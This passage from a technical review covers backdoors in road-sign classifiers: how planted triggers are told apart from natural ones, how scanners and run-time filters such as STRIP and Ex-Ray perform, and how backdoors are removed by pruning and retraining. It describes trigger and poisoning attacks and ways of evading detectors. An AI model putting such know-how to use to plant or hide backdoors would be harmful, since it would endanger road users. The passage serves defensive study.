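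Liu and colleagues suggest that users can keep a model with natural triggers if they take precautions, but should not use one with a planted trigger. That advice seems too lenient for a car if a small natural trigger works on most signs.

### How common natural triggers are

The study of normally trained models examined 56 models from the internet, 40 of which classified images. It found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong label for 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images.

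The total of 315 partly reflects a broad definition that includes composite triggers, which replace about half of one picture with half of another. These worked on 99.95% of images in 20 CIFAR-10 models, which is unsurprising because half the original object is missing. Patches worked on 88.3% of images on average, but slight warping worked on only 31.5%. So a warping trigger that works nearly every time is more likely to have been planted than a patch that works as often.

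Natural triggers appear to come mainly from the training data. Researchers optimised patterns on three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on five others with different architectures, and most of the patterns worked on more than 70% of images. Two suppliers who train on the same road-sign pictures could therefore sell models with the same natural trigger.

### TrojAI's study of sign classifiers

Reese and colleagues describe two studies of natural triggers in the TrojAI sign classifiers. They prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent.

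In the first study, the test team counted the clean models that the best scanners from at least half the teams misclassified. There were 7 out of 50 in June 2020, 2 out of 72 in August 2020, 11 out of 144 in December 2020, 6 out of 144 in February 2021 and 1 out of 108 in September 2022.

These counts do not prove that the models shared a weakness. If four scanners each flagged a random 10% of clean models, at least two would agree on about 5% of the models. The six models from February 2021 had received stronger adversarial training than most. But the team tested many properties, and with only six models, one property could easily have stood out by chance.

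The second study tested the September 2022 classifiers. For each attack, the team chose a source class at random and optimised a patch to make the model mislabel images of that class in a consistent way. They repeated this from five random starting points, on both clean and backdoored models. Some patches were in the corner of the 256-by-256-pixel image and measured 16, 32 or 48 pixels across. Others were on the sign and covered 5–15%, 35–50% or 50–75% of it. The smallest patches on the sign were the most similar to TrojAI's planted polygons.

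The largest corner patches worked well on both clean and backdoored models, probably because the models treated the patch as the main sign. The smallest typically had a success rate below 20%.

On some backdoored models, the smallest patches on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time. Many of these patches were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of them made the model predict that trigger's target class. Among patches that shared no class with a planted trigger, none of the small ones on signs succeeded more than 80% of the time, and results were similar for clean and backdoored models. The planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time.

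The team also tried patches with other content. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always worked on fewer than 10% of images, so the optimised pattern caused most of the effect.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers did not distort the programme's scores. This may not apply to an ordinary supplier's model, because the September 2022 models had defences against adversarial examples. The August 2020 models had no adversarial training, and Liu and colleagues report that up to 40% of the 552 public clean models from that set had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted triggers. The ImageNet model with the 93.82% patch also had no adversarial training.

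#### Natural triggers without a patch

A natural trigger can also be a condition of the scene, such as the time of day. Reese and colleagues studied this with a classifier of satellite images. Within one true class, they compared the error rate *p* on *n* images that met a condition with the error rate *p*′ on *n*′ images that did not. If *p*\* is the error rate on all the images together, the score is

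*z* = (*p* − *p*′) / √(*p*\*(1 − *p*\*)(1/*n* + 1/*n*′))

Suppose a sign classifier misreads 30 of 200 stop signs at night and 40 of 800 during the day. The error rates are 15% and 5%, *p*\* is 7%, and the score is about 5.0, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. For satellite images of military facilities, the score for the hour from 8:00 to 9:00 had an absolute value of 14.3. The score also grows with the number of images, so a high score can reflect a small difference in error rates. The team had not yet tested whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

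### Ex-Ray

Ex-Ray checks whether a pattern found by another scanner is natural, which helps avoid false alarms on clean models. In one clean TrojAI model, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS, the scanner that looks for suspicious neurons, found a patch that made the model classify the first sign as the second, and the patch resembled the second sign's symbol.

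Ex-Ray assumes that a natural trigger works through the features that distinguish the two classes, while a planted one works mostly through other features. Let *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ be the activations of a source-class image and a target-class image at a late layer, and let *B* be the remainder of the network. The method has five steps:

1. Find the smallest mask *m*₁, with a value from 0 to 1 for each neuron, for which exchanging the selected activations also exchanges the labels:

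   *B*((1 − *m*₁) · *a*ₛ + *m*₁ · *a*ₜ) = *t*

   *B*((1 − *m*₁) · *a*ₜ + *m*₁ · *a*ₛ) = *s*

2. Find a second mask, *m*₂, in the same way, using source-class images and copies of them with the pattern added.
3. Compare the masks. The pattern is natural if Σmin(*m*₁, *m*₂) > β · min(Σ*m*₁, Σ*m*₂), where β is a threshold between 0 and 1.
4. If the overlap is too small, use each mask in place of the other. The pattern also counts as natural if the exchanges still produce the intended labels for more than 80% of images.
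5. Clear the model if all the patterns found in it are natural.

The first step requires both equations because a pattern can work by hiding source-class features as well as by adding target-class features. Copying activations in only one direction can miss the hidden features.

Suppose *m*₁ is (1, 0.8, 0, 0) and *m*₂ is (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0.5). The smaller values at each position add up to 1.5, and the smaller mask totals 1.8, so the overlap is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. If *m*₂ were (0, 0.2, 1, 0.8) instead, the overlap would be 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. With a β of 0.8, the first pattern would count as natural, and the second would go on to the fourth step.

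The table shows some of the results on public TrojAI models, before and after adding Ex-Ray.

| Scanner, trigger and round | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, polygons, August 2020 | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71.0% → 88.3% |
| ABS, colour filters, August 2020 | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 62.6% → 87.4% |
| ABS, polygons, December 2020 | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70.2% → 87.0% |
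| ABS, polygons, February 2021 | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44.2% → 85.9% |
| Neural Cleanse, polygons, August 2020 | 180 → 127 of 276 | 332 → 73 of 552 | 48.3% → 73.2% |

Liu and colleagues report that adding Ex-Ray raised accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points for ABS and by 25 for Neural Cleanse. These gains depend on the mix of clean and backdoored models. In the August 2020 polygon test, a scanner that labeled every model clean would have been 66.7% accurate. Neural Cleanse was less accurate than that by itself and only slightly more accurate with Ex-Ray. Ex-Ray also increased the number of backdoored models that ABS missed in that test from 22 to 78.

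Adding Ex-Ray to ABS raised the ROC-AUC on the hidden test models from 0.74 to 0.89 in August 2020 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in February 2021. ROC-AUC does not depend on the mix of clean and backdoored models.

Ex-Ray can fail when two signs are so similar that almost any small disturbance turns one into the other. The disturbance then need not resemble the features that separate the signs, and Ex-Ray may classify it as a planted trigger. The opposite error occurred in a backdoored model whose source and target signs differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white. The planted trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as natural. Both problems could arise with real road signs, many of which have the same shape and differ only in colour or symbol.

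An attack can also violate Ex-Ray's assumption by making the trigger's activations resemble those of the target class. Against the strongest working version of this attack, ABS combined with Ex-Ray still detected the backdoored model but also flagged 65% of the clean ones.

#### Discounting ordinary features during the search

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, point out that a clean class can look suspicious if its ordinary features are unusually strong. Their method uses ten clean images per class to learn which activations represent those features. During the scanner's search, it penalizes candidate patterns that produce similar activations. This should leave little for the search to find in a clean class, while a planted trigger should still work.

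Several scanners were run five times on each of ten clean GTSRB models. The penalty reduced Neural Cleanse's false alarm rate from 38% to 26%. The lowest rate for any scanner was 14%, also with the penalty, and one scanner flagged every clean model. Neural Cleanse had raised no false alarms in its developers' tests, but those included only one clean GTSRB model. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but false alarms on road-sign models are evidently common.

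### Planted and natural features in the training data

A developer who has the training images might hope to find out from them whether a trigger is natural. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that this is impossible without further assumptions. The argument has three premises:

1. An attacker can use a trigger that looks like an ordinary part of a photograph. In one experiment, the researchers added hats to pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else.
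2. Natural features can have the same effect in data that nobody has altered. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer".
3. Nobody has a formal description of how natural images are distributed, so a developer cannot say how many cats in hats would be too many.

A dataset with many photos of cats in hats could come from an attacker using hats as a trigger or from a photographer who happened to take such photos. A method that uses only the data must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

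The third premise is the easiest to avoid in practice. A developer may know who supplied each image, or have a trusted collection in which cats rarely wear hats. The argument also relies on examples rather than a formal proof. It shows that a detection method needs information or assumptions from outside the dataset, but not that detection is hopeless.

#### The strongest-feature assumption

The paper proposes to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on images with a given feature when *k* of the training images contain it. The output is higher when the model agrees more clearly with the label in the dataset. The strength of the feature is

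*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

or the effect of adding one more image with that feature. The assumption is that, at a chosen value of *k*, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of images.

A successful attack makes it plausible that the planted trigger is stronger than any natural feature. The model's output for triggered images is low when the training data contains none of the poisoned images and high when it contains all of them, so it must rise quickly somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

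To estimate the strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 CIFAR-10 models for each experiment, usually each on a random half of the data. They measured how each training image affected the model's output on the others, then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one experiment) and retrained.

Across eight attacks, accuracy on triggered images was between 10.7% and 75.6% before removal and between 83.1% and 85.1% afterwards. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, inverse self-paced learning, did about as well in seven of the eight experiments, but in the eighth it reached only 71.3% on triggered images, compared with 84.7% for the newer method.

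The assumption initially failed in one experiment where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data solved the problem. A developer who does not know how many images are poisoned would have to guess which fraction to use.

The removal rule would delete a tenth of even a clean dataset, starting with images that share a strong natural feature. In a road-sign dataset, those might be the night photographs, though the experiments did not include road signs.

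### How many alarms are real

The scanner from the earlier example flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. If an organisation runs it on 10,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor, it will flag 9 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so only 0.9% of the 1,008 alarms are real.

In general, if π is the share of models with a backdoor, *d* the detection rate and *r* the false alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

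π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*r*)

In this example, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%, or one clean model in 1,110, for half the alarms to be real. The Ex-Ray tests used at most 552 clean models, too few to measure such a low rate.

An alarm still raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 0.9%. A second test of the flagged models can raise it further. The table assumes that every test has the same error rates as the first.

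| Tests that flag the model | Backdoored models | Clean models | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| Two, independent | 8.1 | 99.9 | 7.5% |
| Three, independent | 7.3 | 10.0 | 42% |
| Two, with half the false alarms in common | 8.1 | 499.5 | 1.6% |

Two tests are independent here if the second makes errors at the same rate whether or not the first has flagged the model. Two forms of trigger inversion are unlikely to be independent, because a strong natural trigger could cause errors in both. Ex-Ray is not independent of ABS either, since it examines the patterns that ABS finds. Based on the August 2020 polygon results, adding Ex-Ray to ABS would raise the share of alarms that are real from 0.2% to 2.0%, but the organisation would catch about 7 of the 10 backdoored models instead of 9.

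Scanners from different teams seem to make partly different errors. For the December 2020 models, Reese and colleagues again used decision trees trained on labelled models, this time to combine five scanners from three teams. The combined scanners had an average cross-entropy of 0.149, compared with 0.233 for the best combination from a single team.

Evidence from outside the suspect model is more likely to be independent. Training records may show where the images came from. The buyer could also try the recovered pattern on a trusted model trained on similar images. If the pattern works there too, it is probably natural. If it does not, the result is less clear. The natural triggers that carried over between CIFAR-10 models came from a search on three models at once, so a natural trigger found by searching only one model may not carry over.

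## Filtering triggered images at run time

An operator who cannot rule out a backdoor can still use the model and check each image before the vehicle acts on the model's label. An input filter either flags suspicious images or alters every image so that a trigger no longer works. Qiu and colleagues note that a filter has to run on every image, unlike an inspection of the model, which happens only once.

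### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned the strength of a typical trigger into a way of detecting it. A sticker that makes any sign read as "speed limit" should keep doing so when another picture partly covers the sign. An ordinary stop sign should become hard to recognise. The method has five steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the incoming image.
2. Blend each copy with a different image from the clean set.
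3. Run the network on the blends and record the probability *y*ᵢ that it gives to each class *i*.
4. Calculate the entropy of each blend, *H*ₙ = −Σ*y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ, and take the average, *H* = (1/*N*)Σ*H*ₙ.
5. Flag the image if *H* is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain the network is about each blend. If the network gives a blend a probability of 0.5 for "stop" and 0.5 for "yield", the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives 0.99 for "speed limit" and 0.01 for another class, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Entropy doesn't measure whether the label stays the same from one blend to the next, but in practice low entropy and an unchanging label usually occur together. STRIP needs the network's class probabilities but not its weights or activations.

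To set the threshold, the defender fits a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images alone and chooses the value that 1% of them should fall below. On the GTSRB road signs, clean images had an average entropy of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.19, and the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate was 0.081.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on a 20-layer network with a small trigger that worked on every class, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. STRIP missed none of the triggered images, even at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, so the true miss rate for that model and trigger is probably below 0.15%.

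STRIP does not depend on the trigger being small. On CIFAR-10, it made no errors when the trigger was a faint cartoon spread over the whole image, a kind of trigger that Neural Cleanse tends to miss. An attack that broke STRIP's assumption of a steady label gave clean and triggered images similar entropies, so the usual threshold no longer separated them. The attack also raised the entropies of clean images above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, a change that a defender could notice.

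### A trigger for one source class

The BadNets backdoor needed both the sticker and a stop sign. When STRIP blends a stickered stop sign with a yield sign, it hides part of the stop sign, and the backdoor may stop working. If it does, the entropy of the model's predictions rises, as it would for a clean image.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP against a trigger that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Clean and triggered images still had visibly different entropy distributions, but they concluded that STRIP is not effective against such triggers because a defender has no triggered examples to learn the difference from. Two later studies on GTSRB support this, with STRIP's ROC-AUC against a source-specific attack at 0.51 in one and 0.43 in the other, no better than guessing.

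*IDEA* (2026) applied STRIP to AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. STRIP caught 93.7% of images with a patch trigger but at most 16.9% of those with any other kind of trigger.

### Fixing the false alarm rate in advance

STRIP's threshold relies on the entropies of clean images following a normal distribution. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, removed that assumption. Their framework accepts any score that is higher for more suspicious images. The defender chooses an upper limit α for the false alarm rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, then scores *n* clean images. Let *F̂*(λ) be the share of those images that score at or below λ. The threshold is the λ for which

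*F̂*(λ) = 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

The square root is a safety margin, because a sample of clean images only approximates the full range. With 1,000 clean images and a δ of 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. To keep false alarms below 5%, the defender sets the threshold so that about seven of the 1,000 images exceed it.

The theorem does not cover limits below the margin. A limit of 1% would need more than 18,400 clean images, and the whole GTSRB test set has only 12,630. The theorem's bound is very conservative, though. If the threshold is the highest of 1,000 clean scores, a direct calculation gives a false alarm rate of at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A higher threshold lets more triggered images pass.

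Both calculations require the images captured on the road to come from the same distribution as the clean set, and the clean images to be independent of one another. A clean set from dry summer days is of little use for estimating false alarms in snow. A thousand video frames of 50 signs are equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent images.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. Xian and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee a detection rate without assumptions about the triggered images, which the defender has never seen.

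Their own score measures how far an image's activations are from those of the clean set. Let *a* be the activations at a late layer, *μ* their average over the clean images, and *M* a matrix describing how they normally vary. The score is

*s* = (*a* − *μ*)ᵀ*M*⁻¹(*a* − *μ*)

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where clean images vary little. A thousand images are too few to estimate all of *M* reliably, so the method mixes the measured matrix with a simpler one that assumes equal variation in every direction. The resulting score is called SCM.

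### Following an image through the layers

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses several layers instead of one. A stop sign with a sticker should resemble other stop signs in the early layers and come to resemble speed-limit signs in later ones, while a real speed-limit sign should stay close to its own class throughout.

At each layer, TED++ sorts the clean images from nearest to farthest by how close their activations are to those of the incoming image. It then records the rank of the first clean image that belongs to the predicted class. For example, if the model predicts a speed-limit sign and 30 images of other signs come before the first speed-limit sign, the rank is 31. The incoming image gets the worst possible rank if it is unusually far from even the nearest clean image of the predicted class. TED++ then compares the image's sequence of ranks across the layers with the sequences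 that clean images produce, and flags the image if its sequence does not fit.

The table shows ROC-AUC scores for ranking images on GTSRB. Both studies used an 18-layer ResNet. SCM had 1,000 clean images by default, and TED++ had five per class, or 215.

| Trigger | STRIP (Xian and colleagues) | SCM (Xian and colleagues) | STRIP (Le and colleagues) | TED++ (Le and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
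| Small patch | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Blended pattern | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Slight warping | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Patch, designed for overlap | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Source-specific | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

STRIP fails on warping and source-specific triggers in both studies, but on the patch designed for overlap it scored 0.33 in one and 0.99 in the other. Results must depend heavily on details of the attack or the settings, so the difference between 0.71 for SCM and 0.92 for TED++ on source-specific triggers may not come only from the methods.

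TED++ scored an average of 0.96 on GTSRB across nine attacks, compared with 0.77 for STRIP. Its average fell to 0.88 when it had only two clean images per class. Both newer methods need access to the network's activations, so they cannot protect a sealed unit. All these filters are designed for classifiers. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) found that STRIP and three other filters failed completely on object detectors.

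### Cleaning every image

Input purification alters every image to try to destroy the trigger while leaving the sign readable, so it does not require deciding which images are suspicious.

Blurring is a simple frequency filter that removes fine detail (rapid changes between neighbouring pixels) and keeps broad shapes. This can disrupt a small or faint trigger, but a sticker the size of a Post-it may survive any blur that leaves the number on the sign legible.

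Newer methods damage the image more heavily and then use a generative model to restore it. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) first uses a trusted image-tagging model to describe the image in words and as a list of numerical features. It then blurs the image and uses a text-to-image model to rebuild it, guided by the blurred version and the description. The method assumes that the trigger barely affects the description.

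The table shows what several purifiers cost in clean accuracy on one backdoored GTSRB model, according to Yu and colleagues.

| Purifier | How it alters the image | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.9% |
| BDMAE | Masks suspicious regions and fills them in | 97.0% |
| DataElixir | Restores with a diffusion model, after a check of the labels | 94.3% |
| SemPurify | Blurs, then restores with a description | 93.7% |
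| ZIP | Degrades, then restores with a diffusion model | 90.1% |
| SampDetox | Adds noise, then removes it | 52.2% |
| ShrinkPad | Shrinks and pads | 43.9% |

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. BDMAE lost the least accuracy, but it looks for local triggers, so it defends poorly against patterns that cover the whole image.

Accuracy on a test set may also understate the harm filtering does. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found that purifiers based on diffusion models tend to spoil unfamiliar images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The usual tests miss this problem because their images resemble the training data. Images of rare or foreign road signs could be affected.

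*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces TRIM, a method that alters only the parts of an image that seem to control the label. TRIM divides the image into regions, repaints one at a time and reruns the classifier each time. If the label changes, TRIM treats the region as part of a trigger and repaints it in the final image. It skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because these are more likely to be the main object.

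On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average attack success rate over five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 85.8%. Triggers that differ from image to image still succeeded 16.3% of the time. The study did not include road signs, which could be difficult because the "3" on a 30 km/h sign, like a trigger, is a small region that changes the label when painted over.

### Alarms per hour

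Suppose a car's classifier receives ten cropped images of signs a second and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them. The car would then get 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average.

The car could wait until the filter had flagged three crops in a row, but this may remove few false alarms, because successive crops usually show the same sign in the same light. If the filter's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag all three crops only once in a million sets of three. But if each sign is in view for two seconds and the filter wrongly flags either all 20 of its crops or none, the 360 alarms come from 18 signs, and all 18 would still raise an alarm.

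To average one false alarm an hour, the filter would need a false alarm rate of 0.003%. Gao and colleagues' 2,000 clean images are too few to confirm such a low rate. Testing on 1,000 clean images can support a limit of 0.3%, which would still allow 108 false alarms an hour.

Even a filter with a ROC-AUC of 0.92 might catch most triggered images at a false alarm rate of 10% but very few at 0.003%.

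Purification raises no alarms, but its errors are harder to notice. At ten crops a second, SemPurify's accuracy loss of 4.2 percentage points would mean about 1,500 more misread crops an hour.

### The cost of repeated passes

STRIP runs the network again for every blend. Gao and colleagues found that ten blends were enough on GTSRB. The check added only 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 milliseconds that a normal prediction took, because a data-centre graphics processor could process the blends together.

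Hardware in a car is slower. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a sign-recognition system took 35 milliseconds to classify one sign region in a moving vehicle, compared with 22 in controlled tests. Eleven passes one after another would take 385 milliseconds, during which a car at 71 km/h travels nearly 8 metres. The system could not keep up with ten crops a second at that rate. If the hardware could process the blends together as efficiently as in Gao and colleagues' test, each crop would take about 81 milliseconds, leaving little time for finding and tracking signs.

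SCM and TED++ reuse the activations from the normal pass, so they avoid this extra computation. Repainting can take much longer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 5.9 seconds for one region with a diffusion model and 0.02 seconds with a simple algorithm. *TrustVLA* (2026), a defence for robot-control models, runs a light check on every frame and a more computationally intensive one only after an alarm. A car could do the same with cropped images of signs.

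### After an alarm

In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) object to filters that only flag suspicious images, because a car cannot safely discard an image of a stop sign the way a website can reject an upload. They propose to correct the label instead.

Their method assumes that a trigger shifts the activations of some layer in roughly the same direction for every image. It subtracts the average shift from a flagged image's activations, and the network continues from the result. To test the idea, they gave the method 100 pairs of images with and without a known trigger. At the best layer, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of the model's clean accuracy in more than half of the cases. In the worst case, on GTSRB, accuracy on triggered images was 84.1%, compared with a clean accuracy of 97.5%.

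A car would not have those pairs. Without them, the method estimates the shift from images already identified as triggered, so it needs a filter to find those images and has the least data when the car meets its first triggered sign. The best layer also varies with the attack. TrojAI produced a related network that rejects or corrects suspicious inputs, but that network belongs with the methods for repairing a model.

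Without a reliable correction, the car has to treat the sign as unread and use other evidence, such as a map or a classifier from another supplier trained on different images. If these sources disagree, the car can act on the more cautious reading, unless that means braking hard in traffic. At 360 false alarms an hour, even a gentle slowdown each time would make the car unusable, and if the car handed over control each time, the driver would soon learn to ignore the warning.

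If the car saves the image crops that raised an alarm, engineers can also search them after the drive for a sticker that keeps appearing.

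## Removing a backdoor from a trained classifier

A buyer who suspects a backdoor can reject the model but may have no replacement. Removal methods modify the model to stop the trigger from working while keeping the labels for ordinary signs correct. Most require only the model and a set of clean images.

### What counts as removal

Removal can mean three things, from weakest to strongest:

- The known trigger stops working. A yellow square no longer makes the model read a stop sign as a speed limit.
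- Similar triggers stop working. A larger, paler or slightly displaced square fails too.
- Nothing of the mechanism remains in the weights for an attacker or later training to revive.

In nearly all the experiments, researchers plant a backdoor, apply the removal method and put the same trigger on test images, which measures only whether that exact trigger still works. Reese and colleagues note that a similar but not identical trigger can still activate a backdoor. This matters on the road, where a sticker's appearance changes with the light and the viewing angle. The retraining experiment in the Ex-Ray study came closer to measuring this by finding how large a pattern had to be to work again. Other experiments test whether any of the backdoor remains in the network by trying to revive it, but a failed attempt does not prove that it is gone.

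A low attack success rate also doesn't show that the repaired model labels triggered images correctly. If the model labels a stickered stop sign "yield", the attack has failed by the usual measure, but the car still misreads the sign. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) therefore also measures recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their correct label. Only one of the 18 removal methods it surveys had been tested this way by its developers.

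### Retraining on a recovered trigger

The most direct method uses the result of trigger inversion:

1. Recover a pattern that acts as a trigger in the model.
2. Add it to some of the clean images and keep their correct labels.
3. Continue training on a mixture of altered and unaltered images.

If *x* is a clean image, *x*′ the same image with the pattern and *y* the correct label, the training minimises

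λ · ℓ(*x*, *y*) + (1 − λ) · ℓ(*x*′, *y*)

The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary images. The second trains the model to classify a stop sign with the pattern as a stop sign, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The recovered pattern doesn't have to look exactly like the trigger if it activates the same neurons. But a failed search gives the buyer nothing useful to train on, and Qiu and colleagues showed how often Neural Cleanse fails on deep road-sign networks. MESA and BAERASER instead train a generator to produce a range of possible triggers. Both require the target class and the trigger's approximate size and position, which a buyer rarely knows.

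Neural Cleanse can also prune, or remove, neurons instead of retraining the network. It measures which neurons near the output change most when the pattern is added to clean images, and removes those first. Dunnett and colleagues tested this approach only on CIFAR-10, because the search takes longer with more classes. It did notably worse than fine-pruning, an older method, at both stopping the attack and restoring correct labels.

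### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from the BadNets finding that some neurons respond only to the trigger. Clean images leave these neurons almost inactive, so a defender can look for them without knowing the trigger:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.
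3. Stop when accuracy on clean images has fallen by a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model, which means training it a little further on correctly labelled clean images.

Pruning first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered images, which has no effect. It then removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate falls. Finally, it removes neurons that the classifier needs for clean images, and clean accuracy drops. In three test models, for faces, speech and traffic signs, the attack collapsed after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. A defender cannot see when this happens, because the collapse shows up only on triggered images.

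The traffic-sign model was an object detector with 85% accuracy on clean images. As in one variant of the BadNets experiment, a Post-it made it choose a random wrong class. Since the attacker did not want one particular label, Liu and colleagues defined attack success as

1 − (accuracy on triggered signs / accuracy on clean signs)

For the sign model, attack success is the drop in accuracy when a sign has a Post-it on it. Pruning alone lowered attack success from 98% to 35%, and in a separate comparison fine-pruning lowered it from 99% to 29%. Pruning worked much better on the face model, where it lowered attack success from 99% to 0%.

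Fine-tuning without pruning tends to leave the backdoor in place. The update to a weight is proportional to the activation of the neuron that feeds it, so clean images barely change the weights leading from a neuron they do not activate. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning can also fail in CIFAR-10 models because there is little left to correct. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the model already labelled 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly. With 10% poisoned, it labelled only 92% correctly and fine-tuning changed the activations much more, so a lightly poisoned model can be harder to repair than a heavily poisoned one.

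Pruning alone has a different weakness. It works only if the trigger and ordinary images use different neurons. Against an attack that made them share neurons, fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate on the traffic-sign model from 90% to 37%.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), published in 2021, looks for fragile neurons instead of inactive ones. Small weight changes chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images cause more errors in a backdoored model than in a clean one, and the backdoored model's errors tend to be towards the target class. The changes seem to activate the backdoor without a trigger.

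Dunnett and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Give each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights.
2. Find the changes to the weights and constants, within a limit of ±ε, that most increase the loss on the clean set.
3. Adjust the masks to minimise λ · ℓ(masked model) + (1 − λ) · ℓ(masked model with the harmful changes).
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, then remove the neurons with the lowest mask values.

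The tests used ε = 0.4 and λ = 0.2, so each weight could change by up to 40% of its original size, and the loss with harmful changes counted four times as much as the ordinary loss. A neuron needed to recognize road signs should keep a high mask value because removing it would increase both losses. The mask value should fall for a neuron that mainly makes the model easy to disturb.

In BackdoorBench's CIFAR-10 tests, ANP worked relatively well against all but a few attacks at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. For one attack, it removed 328 neurons at a 5% poisoning rate and 466 at 10%. An earlier study had found ANP ineffective on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 clean images. Adversarial weight masking was designed to fix that problem, but it did consistently worse than ANP in tests by Dunnett and colleagues.

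### Attention distillation

Neural attention distillation (NAD) removes no neurons. It trains the suspect model to respond to the same parts of an image as a cleaner copy of itself:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the clean set. This copy is the teacher, and the original model is the student.
2. Run a clean image through both models and calculate an attention map for each convolutional layer. The map shows where in the image the layer responds most strongly.
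3. Train the student to label clean images correctly and to match the teacher's maps.

A convolutional layer has many channels, each with its own grid of activations. The value of the attention map at one position is

*A* = Σ|*a*ᵢ|ᵖ

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of channel *i* at that position and *p* is greater than 1. If *p* is 2, two channels with activations of 3 and 1 give a value of 10, while two channels with activations of 2 give 8. Strong individual responses therefore count for more. Before comparing the maps, the method scales them to the same overall size, so the student has to match where the teacher responds and not how strongly.

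Reese and colleagues report that NAD needs about 5% of the clean training data, which would be roughly 1,960 images for GTSRB. NAD can fail if the fine-tuned teacher still has the backdoor, because the student may then learn to keep it. In the comparison by Dunnett and colleagues, NAD did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, but its effect on clean accuracy varied more.

### Selective amnesia

Selective amnesia (SEAM), which one of the TrojAI teams developed, relies on neural networks' tendency to lose old abilities when they train on a new task. The defender first trains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to recognise signs, then retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled images. These images restore sign recognition, but they contain no trigger and so do not teach it the backdoor again.

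Both SEAM and confusion training, the method for finding poisoned images, train a model on wrongly labelled clean images. The backdoor survives confusion training because that method also trains on the suspect data, so any poisoned images continue to reinforce the backdoor, whereas SEAM uses only clean images.

Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) is harder to reconcile with SEAM. Like SEAM, it uses only clean images to make the model forget its ordinary task, but it assumes that the backdoor survives and then searches for the neurons responsible. RNP increases the loss on correct labels, whereas SEAM trains on random ones, and this difference may affect what the model forgets. Dunnett and colleagues, who did not test SEAM, found that RNP often left attack success high, so its assumption may not hold for many models. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM outperformed earlier methods on image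 and language tasks, but they give no figures for road signs.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

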